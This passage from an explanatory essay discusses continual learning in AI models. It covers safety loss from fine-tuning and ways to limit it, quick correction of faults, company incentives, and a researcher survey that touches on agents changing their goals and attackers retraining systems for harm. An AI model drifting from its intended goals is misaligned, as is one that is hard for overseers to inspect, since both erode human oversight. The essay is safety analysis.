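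Developers can also limit changes to the weights. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), models trained on school mathematics in the usual way became noticeably less safe. Protecting the internal patterns involved in refusing preserved much more of their safety, with competitive mathematics results. Another possibility is to design systems with a stable part that holds the safety behaviour and a separate part that learns.

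Where some loss is unavoidable, a company could repeat the training that gave the model its character. The essays suggest that a company updating a model daily could include a little of this training each time. This looks promising because, in earlier experiments, small numbers of good examples prevented or repaired most of the damage from other training. However, those experiments involved one or a few rounds of training, and nobody knows whether the method would still work after hundreds.

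Continued learning could also let developers correct mistakes sooner. The developer of an ordinary model may have to wait for the next version to fix a fault properly, while Cursor can train out an unwanted behavior within a day of noticing it. If many copies share what they learn, a correction can reach all of them as quickly as a mistake can.

Whether companies will accept these limits depends partly on how much ability they would lose. According to the essays, companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public systems whose weights can change without limit, especially if text memories are good enough for most jobs. Companies might use such systems internally for hard research problems and release tested copies. But developers of open models may be less cautious, and a large gap in ability would put pressure on everyone else. Byrnes thinks open-ended learning is impossible without changes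 to the weights. If he is right, the most valuable kind of continual learning will also be the hardest to inspect.

### What researchers expect

Safety researchers disagree widely about how soon this will matter. While preparing the forum essays, their writers surveyed ten researchers and published the answers of nine. On whether continual learners would be widespread within three years, five of the seven who answered put the chance below 50%. But four of the six who answered a question about the first transformative AI systems, defined as those able to do most of the world's paid work, thought these would more likely than not be continual learners.

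Eight of nine respondents expected agents of this kind to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected early transformative agents to change their goals significantly as a result. Every respondent expected continual learning to give attackers more opportunities to retrain a system for harmful purposes. The survey was small, and its organisers said it took little effort, so the exact numbers are less informative than the disagreement. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

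Forecasts outside the survey differed just as much. In late 2025, one AI researcher expected a satisfying solution to continual learning within about a year, while another thought fixing this and several other weaknesses would take a decade. Models have made clear progress since then. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. Earlier models had gained little from the same practice, though getting better at one game is much easier than learning a profession. One survey respondent thought continual learning might be closer than the essays assumed, because AI systems inside companies may already use code and instruction files to share a lot of what they learn.
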